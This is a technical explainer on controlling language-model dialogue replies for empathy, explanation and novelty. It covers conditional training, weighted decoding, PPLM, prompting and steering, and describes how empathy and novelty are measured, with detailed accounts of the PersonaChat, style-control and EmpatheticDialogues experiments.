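# Controlling what a language model does in conversation: empathy, explanation and novelty

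## What it means to control a reply, and the ways of doing it

A dialogue system is a computer program that holds a conversation with a person, in text or speech. The earliest ones, in the 1960s, followed hand-written rules. Most new ones run on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Such a model can reply to almost anything, but the designer of a counselling service, a tutor or a brainstorming tool usually needs the next reply to have a particular target behaviour, such as showing empathy, explaining a point, asking a question or offering a new idea. Controlling the model means getting that behaviour reliably while keeping the reply fluent, relevant and correct.

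### From next words to a controlled reply

A language model writes from left to right. Given the conversation so far, x, it assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program draws one word, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are often pieces of words.) The probability of a whole reply y, consisting of the words y₁ to yₙ, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

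p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If "That" has a probability of 0.2 as the opening word, "sounds" has 0.5 after "That", and "awful" has 0.1 after "That sounds", the three words together have a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01. This product has no term for behaviour, so whether the reply consoles or explains depends on what the model learned in training about how people answer messages like x.

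Control adds a condition c, for example "the reply explains something". The aim is now to sample from p(y|x,c), which covers the replies the model might have given anyway but favours those that meet the condition. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, splits this into two factors:

p(y|x,c) ∝ p(y|x) · p(c|x,y)

The factor p(y|x) is the unmodified model's probability for the reply, and it keeps the language natural and on topic. The factor p(c|x,y) is the probability that this reply to this message shows the behaviour. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after multiplying, one divides by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a control method based on this factorisation for text in general.

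An example with invented numbers illustrates the two factors. Suppose a model could give only three replies to a message, and we want it to give an explanation.

| Reply | Probability from the model | Chance that it explains | Product | Share after control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A line of sympathy | 0.9000 | 0.01 | 0.0090 | 10.1% |
| A clear explanation | 0.0999 | 0.80 | 0.0799 | 89.8% |
| "Because reason therefore because" | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.1% |

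The explanation goes from one reply in ten to nine in ten. The string of connectives stays rare, even though it gets the top score from a naive detector of explanations, because the model would hardly ever produce it. Dathathri and colleagues warned that text generated to match the attribute alone soon drifts into unrealistic strings that the detector wrongly scores highly. Their method has a strength setting, and setting it to zero restores the original model. Raising p(c|x,y) to a power is a simple way to add such a setting to the formula. More control is not always better. In the invented example, the gibberish becomes the most likely reply once the power reaches 33.

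The products in the table add up to 0.089, which is how often the unmodified model would explain something unasked. One could therefore control this behaviour by drawing replies until one of them explains, which would take about eleven draws on average. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, point out that this approach can be very inefficient, and it is impractical for a behaviour that turns up once in ten thousand replies. The behaviour is also a property of the finished reply, but the model produces the reply one word at a time. Yang and Klein therefore trained a small classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished one would have the attribute. They tested the method on GPT-2, a 2019 model, which had to complete Shakespeare's couplets with the right metre, the right rhyme and the end of a sentence. The method succeeded in 44% of cases, a fine-tuned version of the same model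 in 21%, and the unmodified model in none. Models have become much better writers since, but as Yang and Klein caution, a method that works from an estimate of p(c|x,y) still cannot guarantee the attribute in every output.

A reply can also meet the condition but get worse in some other way. The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes preserving fluency, helpfulness and diversity in its definition of the task. *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (Madotto, Ishii and colleagues, 2020) gives an early example of failure, in which one chatbot answered the same invitation to go bull riding under several conditions. Under "question", it sensibly asked whether the other person rode regularly or just for fun. Under "business", it agreed to wait until after work, but then said its shift ended in the Middle East, which made no sense.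 Side effects in current models are often harder to spot because a warm, fluent reply can still be wrong.

### Choosing the behaviour and carrying it out

The formula takes c as given, so some part of the system has to choose it. That part is the policy. In older dialogue systems it was a separate component, the dialogue manager, which passed an instruction such as "confirm the date" to a text generator. A policy can consist of written rules, or it can be learned: designers of tutoring systems have used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a reward, to decide at each turn whether to state a fact or to draw it out of the student. Turning the chosen behaviour into an actual reply is realisation. If π(c|x) is the probability that the policy picks behaviour c after conversation x, the system as a whole replies with probability

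p(y|x) under control = Σ_c π(c|x) · p(y|x,c)

and errors can enter through either term. A chatbot with no explicit policy still has one in effect, namely whatever mixture of behaviours its training left in it.

Suppose a user writes "I failed my driving test again" and wants to know what keeps going wrong. If the system chooses empathy, the policy has failed, however kind the reply is. If it chooses explanation but the model produces sympathy, the policy was right but the realisation failed. Control accuracy, the share of replies judged to carry out the requested behaviour, measures only realisation, so a system could score 95% and still choose the wrong behaviour in half its turns.

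### One message, three replies and seven methods

If the goal is empathy, a good reply to the driving-test message might be, "Oh no, I feel really sad for you. It must be crushing to go through all those nerves again and get the same result. Is it the thought of telling people that's weighing on you?" If the goal is explanation, it might be, "In Britain a single serious fault fails the whole test, however well you drove otherwise. Pulling out so that another driver has to brake can count as one, because the examiner is judging danger to others." If the goal is novelty, it might be, "You could spend your next lesson in the passenger seat while your instructor drives a test route with deliberate mistakes, and mark them the way an examiner would."

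The oldest way to get any of these is heuristic control, in which a person writes both the rules and the wording. A rule might look for "failed" and "test" in the message and fill in the template "I'm so sorry about your ___". The developer knows in advance everything the system can say, but "My brother failed his test, ha!" would trigger the same rule.

Retrieval finds a stored message that resembles the new one, perhaps "Flunked my road test today", and reuses the reply somebody gave to it. The reply is usually fluent because a person wrote it, but it may not address the "again" in the new message, which accounts for much of the distress.

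The remaining methods generate new text. Conditional training learns p(y|x,c) directly. Developers label each training reply with its behaviour, and after training they can request an explanation by putting the label "explanation" in front of the driving-test message. The best-performing model in *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* (2020) took its style from an added token like this. Developers can request only behaviours that somebody labelled before training.

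Fine-tuning changes p(y|x) itself. Further training on a few thousand supportive replies would make the model respond with sympathy by default when someone mentions a failed test, with no label needed. But those replies differ from the model's usual output in many ways besides sympathy, and Yang and Klein note that it is hard to separate that one attribute from the other changes.

Weighted decoding adjusts the scores of candidate words as the model writes, without changing the trained model. When the target is an explanation, it raises the score of "because". But single words are a rough proxy for a behaviour, since a reply like "I'm sad because you're sad" contains "because" without explaining anything about driving.

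Prompting means writing the request in the input in ordinary language, such as "Give one likely reason for the failure and leave out the consolation." It is now the usual method because developers train chat models to follow instructions. To get novelty, *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tried a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that described the model as "a producer of unique answers".

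A steering vector is a direction added to the model's activations, the internal values from which it computes the next word. Researchers usually derive the vector by comparing activations on texts with and without the behaviour. An empathy vector would make the driving-test reply warmer with no instruction in the prompt. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) report that steering often does worse than prompting. They found that a prompt affects some tokens strongly and others barely at all, and that popular steering methods do not reproduce this pattern.

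### Turning each aim into a measurement

To compare these methods, someone has to decide what counts as empathy, explanation or novelty. Much research on supportive dialogue uses EPITOME, a scheme that Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, developed with clinical psychologists. It scores a reply from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong) on three parts:

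- Emotional reactions express warmth, compassion or concern. "Everything will be fine" is weak; "I feel really sad for you" is strong, since it names the emotion.
- Interpretations communicate an understanding of what the person is going through. "I understand how you feel" is weak and "This must be terrifying" strong.
- Explorations ask about feelings and experiences the person has not mentioned. "What happened?" is weak because it would fit any message, whereas "Are you feeling alone right now?" is strong.

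The sympathetic driving-test reply should get a 2 on each part. The other two replies should get a 0 on every part, because under EPITOME a reply that only gives facts or advice communicates no empathy. Sharma and colleagues had eight trained crowdworkers label 10,143 pairs of messages and replies from the support network TalkLife and from Reddit, and trained a classifier that reproduced the labels with about 80% accuracy. The scores describe the empathy a text expresses, which may differ from what its recipient perceives. They also may not always reflect the message being answered. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Lee and colleagues that models predicting empathy tend to ignore what the first speaker said.

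Explanation has a more demanding test, which is whether the listener learns. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, compare two groups of people on problems neither has seen before. One group has studied examples alone and the other has studied the machine's explanations, and the effect of the explanation is the difference between their average scores:

effect = average score with explanations − average score without

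In their trial, people learned to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test, then tried the same strategy on blocked water pipes and on searching an ordered list. Explanations from a pipeline of language models gave no advantage over studying alone. Short explanations by experts helped only the learners who had started out stronger. The results are exploratory, but the design carries over easily to learner drivers. One group would get explanations of serious faults, another would get only examples, and both would judge junctions they had never seen.

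Novelty needs a point of comparison, because a reply can only be new relative to the replies one would have expected. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, collect a set of reference replies R from the unmodified model and define the novelty of a reply y as its distance to the nearest of them:

novelty(y) = min d(y, r), over all r in R

Here d is any measure of how much two replies differ. Using the nearest reference makes the score strict, because a reply scores low if it resembles even one stock answer. Chen and colleagues distinguish novelty from quality and from diversity, which is the average distance between two replies from the same system. A model that switches between the stock replies "You'll get it next time" and "Practise your parking" has some diversity but no novelty. Advice to sit the next test in disguise would be novel but useless to the person asking.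 In their experiments on three open-weight models, switching among carefully selected system prompts raised novelty from 1.00 to 3.34 on a judge's scale of 1 to 5, while quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30.

### Who or what does the scoring

Human ratings are the usual reference, but they depend heavily on who does the rating. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts and crowdworkers assess 200 supportive conversations under four schemes, including EPITOME. The crowdworkers gave higher average marks than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. The experts did not always agree with one another. Their median kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.76 for explorations and 0.29 for interpretations. Explorations involve asking questions, which are easier to spot in a text than the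 understanding that interpretations convey. Where the people seeking support had rated the replies themselves, the experts' marks matched theirs less well than the crowdworkers' did (0.11 against 0.33), although Kumar and colleagues suspect that both seekers and crowdworkers may mark generously.

Classifiers, models trained on labelled examples to detect an attribute, are consistent and take little compute to run. Their scores are less reliable when the same classifier both guides a system and grades it. In the 2020 chatbot experiments by Madotto and colleagues, the best method scored 96.5% on the classifier that had steered the replies and picked the best of ten candidates, but 70.0% on a separately trained classifier. Using an independent scorer removes that circularity but does not establish the true level. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an EPITOME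 classifier and a language model scored the same Llama 3.1 replies for interpretations. The classifier's average was 0.46 out of 2, and the language model's was 1.875. Scores from different instruments therefore cannot be compared directly, even when both are labelled EPITOME.

A language model in that role is called a model judge. Kumar and colleagues found that model judges came close to expert reliability on empathy, mostly on the questions where experts agree with each other. Critics have long complained that model judges favour long replies, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found this preference in most of the models it tested, though Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards concise replies. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no such preference in 21 judges, but their agreement scores on hard items varied widely, with an average kappa of 0.770 for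 three Anthropic models and 0.467 for three OpenAI models. The more serious weakness is that a judge scores how a reply reads, not its effect on the reader. In the circuit study by Ai and colleagues, model judges rated the pipeline's explanations above hand-written templates, but those explanations taught people nothing extra.

Distinct-n, which needs no judge, divides the number of different n-word sequences in a set of replies by the total number of words, so repetition lowers the score. It measures variety of wording. "Everyone passes eventually" and "You'll get there someday" make the same point but share no words, so they get a perfect 1.0 for single words. "Try an automatic car" and "Try an earlier slot" get only 0.75, even though they offer two different ideas. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) makes the same criticism of Distinct-n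 and similar metrics, and proposes measuring the spread of replies across classes of ideas. Zhang and colleagues had taken a similar approach in NoveltyBench, which counts two replies as different only if someone who had read one would still benefit from reading the other. By that count, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 different answers in ten attempts. The count is itself subject to error because it relies on a classifier that agreed with human labels 79% of the time.

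## The PersonaChat experiment with control codes and weighted decoding

See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, judged control by whole conversations instead of single replies. They took a chatbot with several well-known faults, added controls for four attributes, and had people chat with 28 versions of it. They also compared two control methods, conditional training (whose labels are often called control codes) and weighted decoding.

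The chatbots were tested on PersonaChat, a task in which two strangers get to know each other. Each receives a short persona with lines such as "I'm left handed" and chats in character for six to eight turns. The underlying model was a two-layer LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes text one word at a time. The researchers trained it on 2.5 million Twitter messages with their replies, then on 8,939 PersonaChat conversations. It wrote each reply by beam search, extending 20 high-scoring partial replies in parallel and keeping the best finished one.

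Without control, almost 47% of the two-word sequences in this chatbot's replies had already appeared in its earlier replies, compared with under 5% for people. It also gave generic answers such as "I like all kinds of music" and unrelated ones such as "Do you have any pets?" The four controls, each with a simple automatic measure, therefore covered repetition (repeated word sequences), specificity (how rare the words were), relatedness to the other person's last message (the similarity between numerical representations of message and reply), and question-asking (the presence of a question mark).

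### Conditional training

Conditional training for specificity begins with a program that labels the data. The program gives each word a rareness of log(R/c), where R is the number of replies in the data and c is the number that contain the word, and rescales this value to between 0 and 1. A reply's specificity is the average rescaled rareness of its words. The program then sorts the replies by specificity into ten levels, each with the same number of replies.

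Each level gets its own list of ten numbers, which the model receives as an extra input at every word. Training continues on the same conversations, with the level z included:

loss = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here T is the length of the reply, and the loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the words the person actually wrote. The level carries information about those words, so the model lowers its loss by learning to use the level. After training, when someone mentioned studying law, the model replied "Sounds like you are a great person!" at level 0 and "That sounds like a rewarding career!" at level 8.

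See and colleagues controlled question-asking with eleven levels, from 0 to 10. They trained level 7, for instance, on a mixture in which 70% of the replies contained a question mark. The designer sets the rate for the whole conversation, while the model keeps the turn-by-turn policy described in the previous section and decides which replies should contain the questions. See and colleagues found that the model was generally good at telling when to ask, and that leaving the decision to it was easier than building a separate component.

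The method depends on the training examples, and it failed for repetition because people rarely repeat themselves badly enough for a model to learn what the label means. It also failed for relatedness, although every reply had a label. The model learned features of the reply itself, such as a question mark, but learned only a weak link between the label and how well the reply fitted the message.

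### Weighted decoding

Weighted decoding needs no labelled examples. At each step, it gives every candidate word v the score

score(v) = log p(v | x, y so far) + Σᵢ λᵢ · fᵢ(v)

Each feature fᵢ is a number computed for the word, such as its rarity, and λᵢ is a weight the designer chooses. Beam search adds up these scores over the whole reply. If the program draws words at random instead, a word's new probability is proportional to p(v) · exp(Σᵢ λᵢfᵢ(v)). The second factor replaces p(c|x,y) in Bayes' rule, but it is computed from hand-picked features of a single word.

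In a blog post on the project, See illustrates the method with a choice between "I like watching movies" and "I like watching sunrises". Suppose rareness is the only feature and the model has only three words to choose from after "I like watching", with these invented numbers.

| Next word | Rareness | Log-probability | Probability before | With weight 4 | With weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
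| movies | 0.1 | −0.22 | 80.0% | 33.0% | 1.1% |
| sunrises | 0.6 | −1.63 | 19.5% | 59.4% | 41.2% |
| wherewithal | 1.0 | −5.30 | 0.5% | 7.5% | 57.7% |

With a weight of 4, "sunrises" scores −1.63 + 4 × 0.6 = 0.77, and "movies" scores −0.22 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.18. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the sum of the results turns them back into probabilities, and "sunrises" is now the most likely word. Once the weight passes about 9.2, "wherewithal" becomes the most likely. The log-probability is fixed while the bonus grows with the weight, so a large enough weight always favours the word with the largest bonus, even if it makes little sense.

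The real chatbot went wrong in the same way. In reply to the law student, it said "That sounds like a lot of fun!" with no weighting, and with a weight of 3 it added "How long have you been studying?" With a weight of 7 it claimed to have majored in "practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and with a weight of 10 it produced a string of rare words from several languages. Weighting relatedness had a similar effect. When asked about going for coffee, the chatbot first answered that it did so when it was not playing the piano. A moderate weight gave "I do, usually at starbucks", and a high one gave a list of drinks. See and colleagues report that replies stop making sense at different weights for different messages, so no single weight is safe for all of them.

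But weighted decoding worked very well for controlling repetition. A program can easily check whether a word would complete a two-word sequence that the chatbot has used before, and a negative weight makes that word less likely. A weight of minus infinity prevents the chatbot from using it.

Question-asking is harder to control with weighted decoding's single-word features because a question is a property of a whole sentence. The closest feature is whether a word is on a list such as "how", "what", "who" and "?". A negative weight on that list discourages harmless statements like "I'm learning how to knit". A positive weight can produce "Who? When? How?", which scores highly but is not a sensible question. Conditional training labelled each finished reply by whether it contained a question mark, so the model could learn to form whole questions. Across the control levels, the share of replies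 containing a question ranged from 1.4% to 97.7%.

The two methods also interfered with each other. With the repetition control on, the question rate at the top level reached only 79.7%, because the control penalised openings that many questions share, such as "do you". See and colleagues got the rate back up to 99.5% by applying that penalty only when choosing among finished replies.

### How people rated the chatbots

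Over 100 crowdworkers tested each version, chatting for six turns and then answering questions about eight aspects of the conversation, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Engagingness measured how much they had enjoyed the chat, and humanness measured whether they thought they had been talking to a person. See and colleagues adjusted the scores for differences between raters. The versions that controlled questions or specificity also controlled repetition.

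| Version | Engagingness | Humanness | Making sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people talking | 3.04 | 3.35 | 3.68 |
| Uncontrolled, beam search | 2.29 | 1.71 | 3.35 |
| Repetition control | 2.82 | 2.40 | 3.58 |
| Questions in 65.7% of replies | 2.99 | 2.35 | 3.47 |
| Questions in 99.5% of replies | 2.74 | 2.19 | 3.45 |
| Specificity, weight 4 | 2.96 | 2.44 | 3.54 |
| Specificity, weight 8 | 2.39 | 1.80 | 2.87 |

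Repetition control accounts for about three quarters of the gain in engagingness between the uncontrolled chatbot and the best one. Controlling questions and specificity added a further 0.17 and 0.14, and each score has a standard deviation of about 0.12. A version with stricter repetition control, which also stopped the chatbot from parroting the other person, scored 2.97 without question or specificity control. See and colleagues noticed its advantage only after they had built the question and specificity versions on the weaker setting. The evidence that reducing repetition improved the chats is therefore much stronger than the evidence that asking more questions did. See later added that beam search is a key cause of repetitive and generic text, and that drawing words at random may work better, so some of the benefit of control came from making up for a poor choice of decoding method.

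The chatbot scored highest for engagingness when it asked questions in about two thirds of its replies, far more often than the 28.8% in conversations between people. It scored highest for listening at a lower rate, 48.9%. Even when it asked questions in almost every reply, only 11.9% of crowdworkers thought it asked too many. PersonaChat participants are told to get to know each other, and See and colleagues caution that constant questions may be less welcome in ordinary life.

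For relatedness, no weight worked better than leaving the control off. After reading 100 examples, the researchers had judged that a weight of 5 made the chatbot less likely to ignore the user. But crowdworkers rated that version a slightly worse listener, 3.13 against 3.21, perhaps because it used rarer words and made less sense. A control can therefore greatly increase its automatic measure, here from 0.14 to 0.44, without improving people's ratings of the quality it was meant to measure.

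The measured effect of specificity on interestingness depended on the evaluation method. In the main study, interestingness rose only from 2.84 to 2.94 with a weight of 4. When crowdworkers read two conversations side by side and picked the more interesting speaker, 75.5% preferred that version to the one with repetition control alone. With a weight of 6, the share was 84.1%, although that version made less sense to the people who chatted with it.

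The question-asking chatbot scored within 0.05 of humans on enjoyment. It also matched the raw enjoyment score of the winner of a 2018 PersonaChat competition, a larger model trained on about twelve times as much text. But it scored a full point below humans on humanness. A chatbot can be enjoyable to talk to while making errors that reveal it isn't human, and one of See's sample chats scored 3 for enjoyment and 1 for humanness. See also suggests that crowdworkers paid to chat under an invented persona may be dull to talk to, which would make the human enjoyment score easy to match.

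Finding good settings took many hours of chatting with the chatbots, in addition to the crowdworkers' time. Abigail See compared this tuning to QWOP, a computer game in which the player controls a runner's leg muscles with four separate keys.

### Retrieval, gradients and style tokens

A year later, *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue*, by Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues, compared three ways of controlling a much larger chatbot, with 2.7 billion parameters. The 217 target styles included "curious", "sympathetic" and "knowledgeable", which are closer to empathy and explanation than a count of question marks is.

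One method combined retrieval with style transfer. The system retrieved a reply from its training data and added it and the name of a style to the conversation. The model then wrote a new reply from all three. The retrieved reply made control slightly worse. In ordinary conversations, a classifier recognised the requested style in 3.3% of the replies, against 5.7% for a similarly trained model without retrieval. The experiment tested only style, not whether the retrieved replies were more relevant. Other work tested retrieval for empathy on a different dataset, EmpatheticDialogues.

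The second method was PPLM, which Dathathri and colleagues had developed for text in general. It changes the model's internal activations during writing and leaves the trained weights as they are. For every new word, the program does the following:

1. It runs the model on the text so far. A small attribute model, which can be a classifier or a list of topic words, estimates how likely the text is to have the requested attribute.
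2. It computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the stored activations would raise that estimate fastest, and shifts the activations that way. It usually repeats this three to ten times, with a penalty for moving the next-word probabilities far from the original ones.
3. It computes new next-word probabilities from the shifted activations, blends them with the original probabilities, and draws a word.

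With H for the stored activations, Δ for the accumulated shift and a for the attribute, each shift is

Δ ← Δ + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + Δ)

The step size α sets how far to move, and γ controls how strongly the program evens out large and small gradients. Because the shift happens before the model chooses a word, it can raise the probability of words that nobody listed. When Dathathri and colleagues steered towards science with a list of keywords, "question" and "philosophers" appeared in the text before any word on the list. Weighted decoding raises the probability of only the listed words. In their tests on GPT-2, people judged 47.8% of PPLM's texts to be on topic, against 35.7% for weighted decoding. For positive or negative sentiment, the figures were 61.1% for PPLM, 18.9% for weighted decoding and 19.3% for the unmodified model. Some of PPLM's advantage came from generating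 several drafts and keeping the one its classifier scored highest. In another round of ratings, sentiment accuracy was 73.7% with this selection and 39.6% without it.

PPLM did much worse with many styles. Smith and colleagues first repeated the sentiment task, where PPLM scored 76.7% and conditional training scored 82.2%. With 217 styles, PPLM scored 1.7% and conditional training 7.1%, while guessing would score about 0.5%. PPLM was also slow, taking 45.6 seconds per reply compared with 1.7 for conditional training, because it runs the model forwards and backwards several times for each word. Its main advantage was that it took less time to prepare. For sentiment, training the classifier took 0.4 hours, compared with 10.5 hours for training the whole model.

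The third method was conditional training, which added the style's name to the conversation as a token. Smith and colleagues had no large set of self-contained conversations with style labels, so they trained a classifier on labelled chats about images and used it to label four ordinary dialogue datasets. For one version of the model, they hid the label in a quarter of the examples, which kept it fluent when nobody requested a style. The approach suits any behaviour for which a reasonable classifier exists. The classifier here picked the right style for only 13.0% of human replies, so the low percentages above partly reflect the difficulty of telling 217 styles apart.

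Human testers had an easier task, choosing among five styles after a conversation. They picked the requested style 34.9% of the time for the version with partly hidden labels and 41.3% of the time for the version that always had labels. When no style was requested, the figures were 18.2% and lower, about what guessing would give. For the version with partly hidden labels, requesting a style lowered the humanness rating from 4.10 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Ratings for empathy, relevance and engagingness did not change significantly, though individual replies could still be off topic. For example, when someone mentioned studying English, the "scholarly" chatbot replied that psychology was a very interesting subject.

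### Control during decoding since 2020

Researchers later replaced the word lists with trained classifiers. Yang and Klein's FUDGE, for instance, uses a classifier to estimate the probability that the finished text will have the desired attribute, and adds the log of that estimate to each candidate word's log-probability. Liang and colleagues describe FUDGE as simpler and more effective than PPLM because it changes word scores directly instead of adjusting hidden activations.

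Chat models later learned to follow instructions. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (2024) compared prompting with FUDGE and two other decoding methods on avoiding toxic text and controlling sentiment. With the best prompts, instruction-trained models outperformed all three methods and came close to text written by people, with similar fluency. For simple attributes like these, prompting had become the better starting point.

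Work on weighted decoding continues under the name of inference-time alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour during writing without retraining it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the usual rule for scoring the next word:

score(yₜ) = log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + w · r(x, y₁, …, yₜ)

This formula replaces the hand-made word feature in the 2019 formula with a learned reward r for the reply so far. The proposed method also calculates the balance between reward and safety cost, which designers would otherwise tune by hand. In *LLMdoctor* (2026), a small model supplies the scores that guide a large one word by word. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses gradients, as PPLM does, but inserts nudging tokens at only a few positions, which keeps the writing more stable. All three methods target general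 human preferences or safety, so they offer little evidence about empathy or explanation.

Developers who rent a model over the internet often cannot use such methods because they have no access to the word scores. Some services used to offer a simple form of weighted decoding through a setting called logit_bias, which adds a number to the score of a chosen token. Microsoft's documentation from 2025 lists it as unsupported for reasoning models, along with the penalties for repetition. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces, also warns that support for settings varies, particularly among newer reasoning models. Providers are also withdrawing general controls on randomness. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores temperature, the setting for how randomly it picks words, and the documentation of LiteLLM,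 a tool for calling many different models, states that Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any value but the default. Such developers have to put their requests in the prompt, as later methods for novelty such as verbalized sampling do.

Hard constraints, such as requiring a reply to be valid computer code or fit a fixed format, are the exception. A program can enforce them by forbidding every word that would break the rules, which amounts to a weight of minus infinity. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) describes this as widely deployed, including in OpenAI's interface. But forbidding words one at a time can distort how often the model gives each valid reply. Suppose a model starts 90% of its replies with "Well" and 10% with "Why", and that 1% of the "Well" replies and all of the "Why" replies satisfy the constraint. Valid "Well" replies are then 0.9% of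 all replies and valid "Why" replies are 10%, so "Why" should start 92% of valid replies. A word-by-word filter allows both openings because either can lead to a valid reply, so it starts with "Why" only 10% of the time.

In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin and LeBrun (2025) call the standard procedure "both slow and greedy". Their alternative generates several candidates and weights them to correct the resulting distortion. It also checks far fewer words against the constraint. The method needs fewer checks when the model's own output is closer to satisfying the constraint, so it runs faster with stronger models.

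## Retrieved and generated replies on EmpatheticDialogues

In *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (2018), Rashkin, Smith and colleagues compared how empathetic retrieved and generated replies were. They also released their data, EmpatheticDialogues, a set of 24,850 short conversations that researchers still use in 2026.

### Collecting the conversations

Rashkin and colleagues hired 810 US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker picked an emotion word and described, in one to three sentences, a time when they had felt that way. Two workers then exchanged four to eight messages, in which the speaker brought up the situation and the listener responded. The listener saw neither the emotion word nor the description, and had to work out the feeling from the conversation. One speaker, whose word was "proud", wrote "I finally got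 promoted today at work!" and the listener answered "Congrats! That's great!"

The 32 emotion words range from "joyful" and "grateful" to "ashamed" and "terrified". The researchers steered workers towards the words people had chosen least, which kept the mix fairly even. The rarest, "faithful", covers 1.9% of the training conversations, and the most common, "surprised", covers 5.1%. The label marks what the speaker felt in the situation but doesn't specify how the listener should respond, so it is not a label for a target behaviour. For example, one frightened speaker may need reassurance, while another may need to be asked a question.

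### How a system retrieves a reply

A retrieval system of this kind has two encoders, networks that turn a text into a vector, or list of numbers. One encodes the conversation so far, x, as h_x, and the other encodes each stored reply y as h_y. The score of a reply is the dot product h_x · h_y, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities over the whole store Y:

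p(y|x) = exp(h_x · h_y) / Σ exp(h_x · h_y′), summed over all y′ in Y

The system returns the reply with the highest probability. The following example uses invented two-number vectors, with h_x = (2, 1) for the message "My son failed his exams!"

| Stored reply | Vector | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oh no! Did he not study?" | (1, 1) | 3 | 70.5% |
| "I'm sorry to hear that." | (1, 0) | 2 | 26.0% |
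| "Congrats! That's great!" | (−1, 2) | 0 | 3.5% |

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and the encoders learn them from examples. Rashkin and colleagues trained on batches of 512 conversations, each paired with the reply a person gave. For each conversation, the other 511 replies were treated as wrong answers, and the loss was −log p of the right one. Training therefore moves a message's vector towards the vectors of replies people give to such messages.

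The system encodes replies separately from the conversation, so it can encode its whole store in advance and answer quickly. But it compares the conversation and the reply only as finished vectors, so a detail such as whose exams they were counts only if both vectors preserve it. One version of the system answered the message about the son with suitable sympathy, but as if the grade were the speaker's own: "Oh no! I'm so sorry! I hope you could pull your grade up!"

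### The original human ratings

Rashkin and colleagues first trained retrieval and generative models on 1.7 billion Reddit conversations. The larger of the two retrieval models was built on BERT, a 2018 model for encoding text. Crowdworkers then rated replies from 1 to 5 on empathy (whether the reply showed understanding of the speaker's feelings), relevance and fluency, with at least 100 ratings per model. The average ratings have standard errors of about 0.1.

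| Source of the reply | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved from Reddit | 2.82 | 3.03 | 4.14 |
| Retrieved from EmpatheticDialogues | 3.45 | 3.55 | 4.47 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 3.76 | 3.76 | 4.37 |
| Best BERT retrieval system | 4.03 | 3.98 | 4.65 |
| Generated, before fine-tuning | 2.31 | 2.21 | 3.89 |
| Generated, after fine-tuning | 3.25 | 3.33 | 4.30 |
| Human listener | 4.19 | 4.55 | 4.68 |

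Swapping the store of replies raised the empathy score from 2.82 to 3.45 without any change to the model, and half an hour of fine-tuning added another 0.31. With retrieval, much of the control comes from choosing which replies to store. Retrieval scored higher than generation at every stage, though the generator's weakness was partly due to its training. A slightly larger generator, trained for longer, scored 3.6 after fine-tuning.

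The best retrieval system reused replies that people had written for other conversations. It came within 0.16 of people on empathy and 0.03 on fluency, but trailed them by 0.57 on relevance.

That system placed a topic label, from a classifier trained on newsgroup posts, in front of each text. In the BERT version, the topic label raised empathy from 3.71 to 4.03, while an emotion label in the same position raised it to 3.93. In the smaller system, the emotion label lowered empathy to 3.44. The gains in empathy therefore did not clearly come from telling the system what the speaker felt.

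### What a stored reply guarantees

Retrieval lets a designer read every reply the system can give before any user does. One person spending 20 seconds on each reply could vet 20,000 in about 111 hours, and would have to do it only once. A generated reply is new each time, so any check has to run while the user waits.

The guarantee holds only if someone reads the replies. Rashkin and colleagues spot-checked conversations by their most active workers. Loh and Raamkumar (2023) object in *Harnessing Large Language Models' Empathetic Response Generation Capabilities for Online Mental Health* that the listeners were not required to have mental health training, so the data may include judgemental or unempathetic replies. They cite a study by Montiel and colleagues in which volunteers who scored high on an emotional quotient test gave a sample of the replies lower empathy ratings than the dataset's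 original ones.

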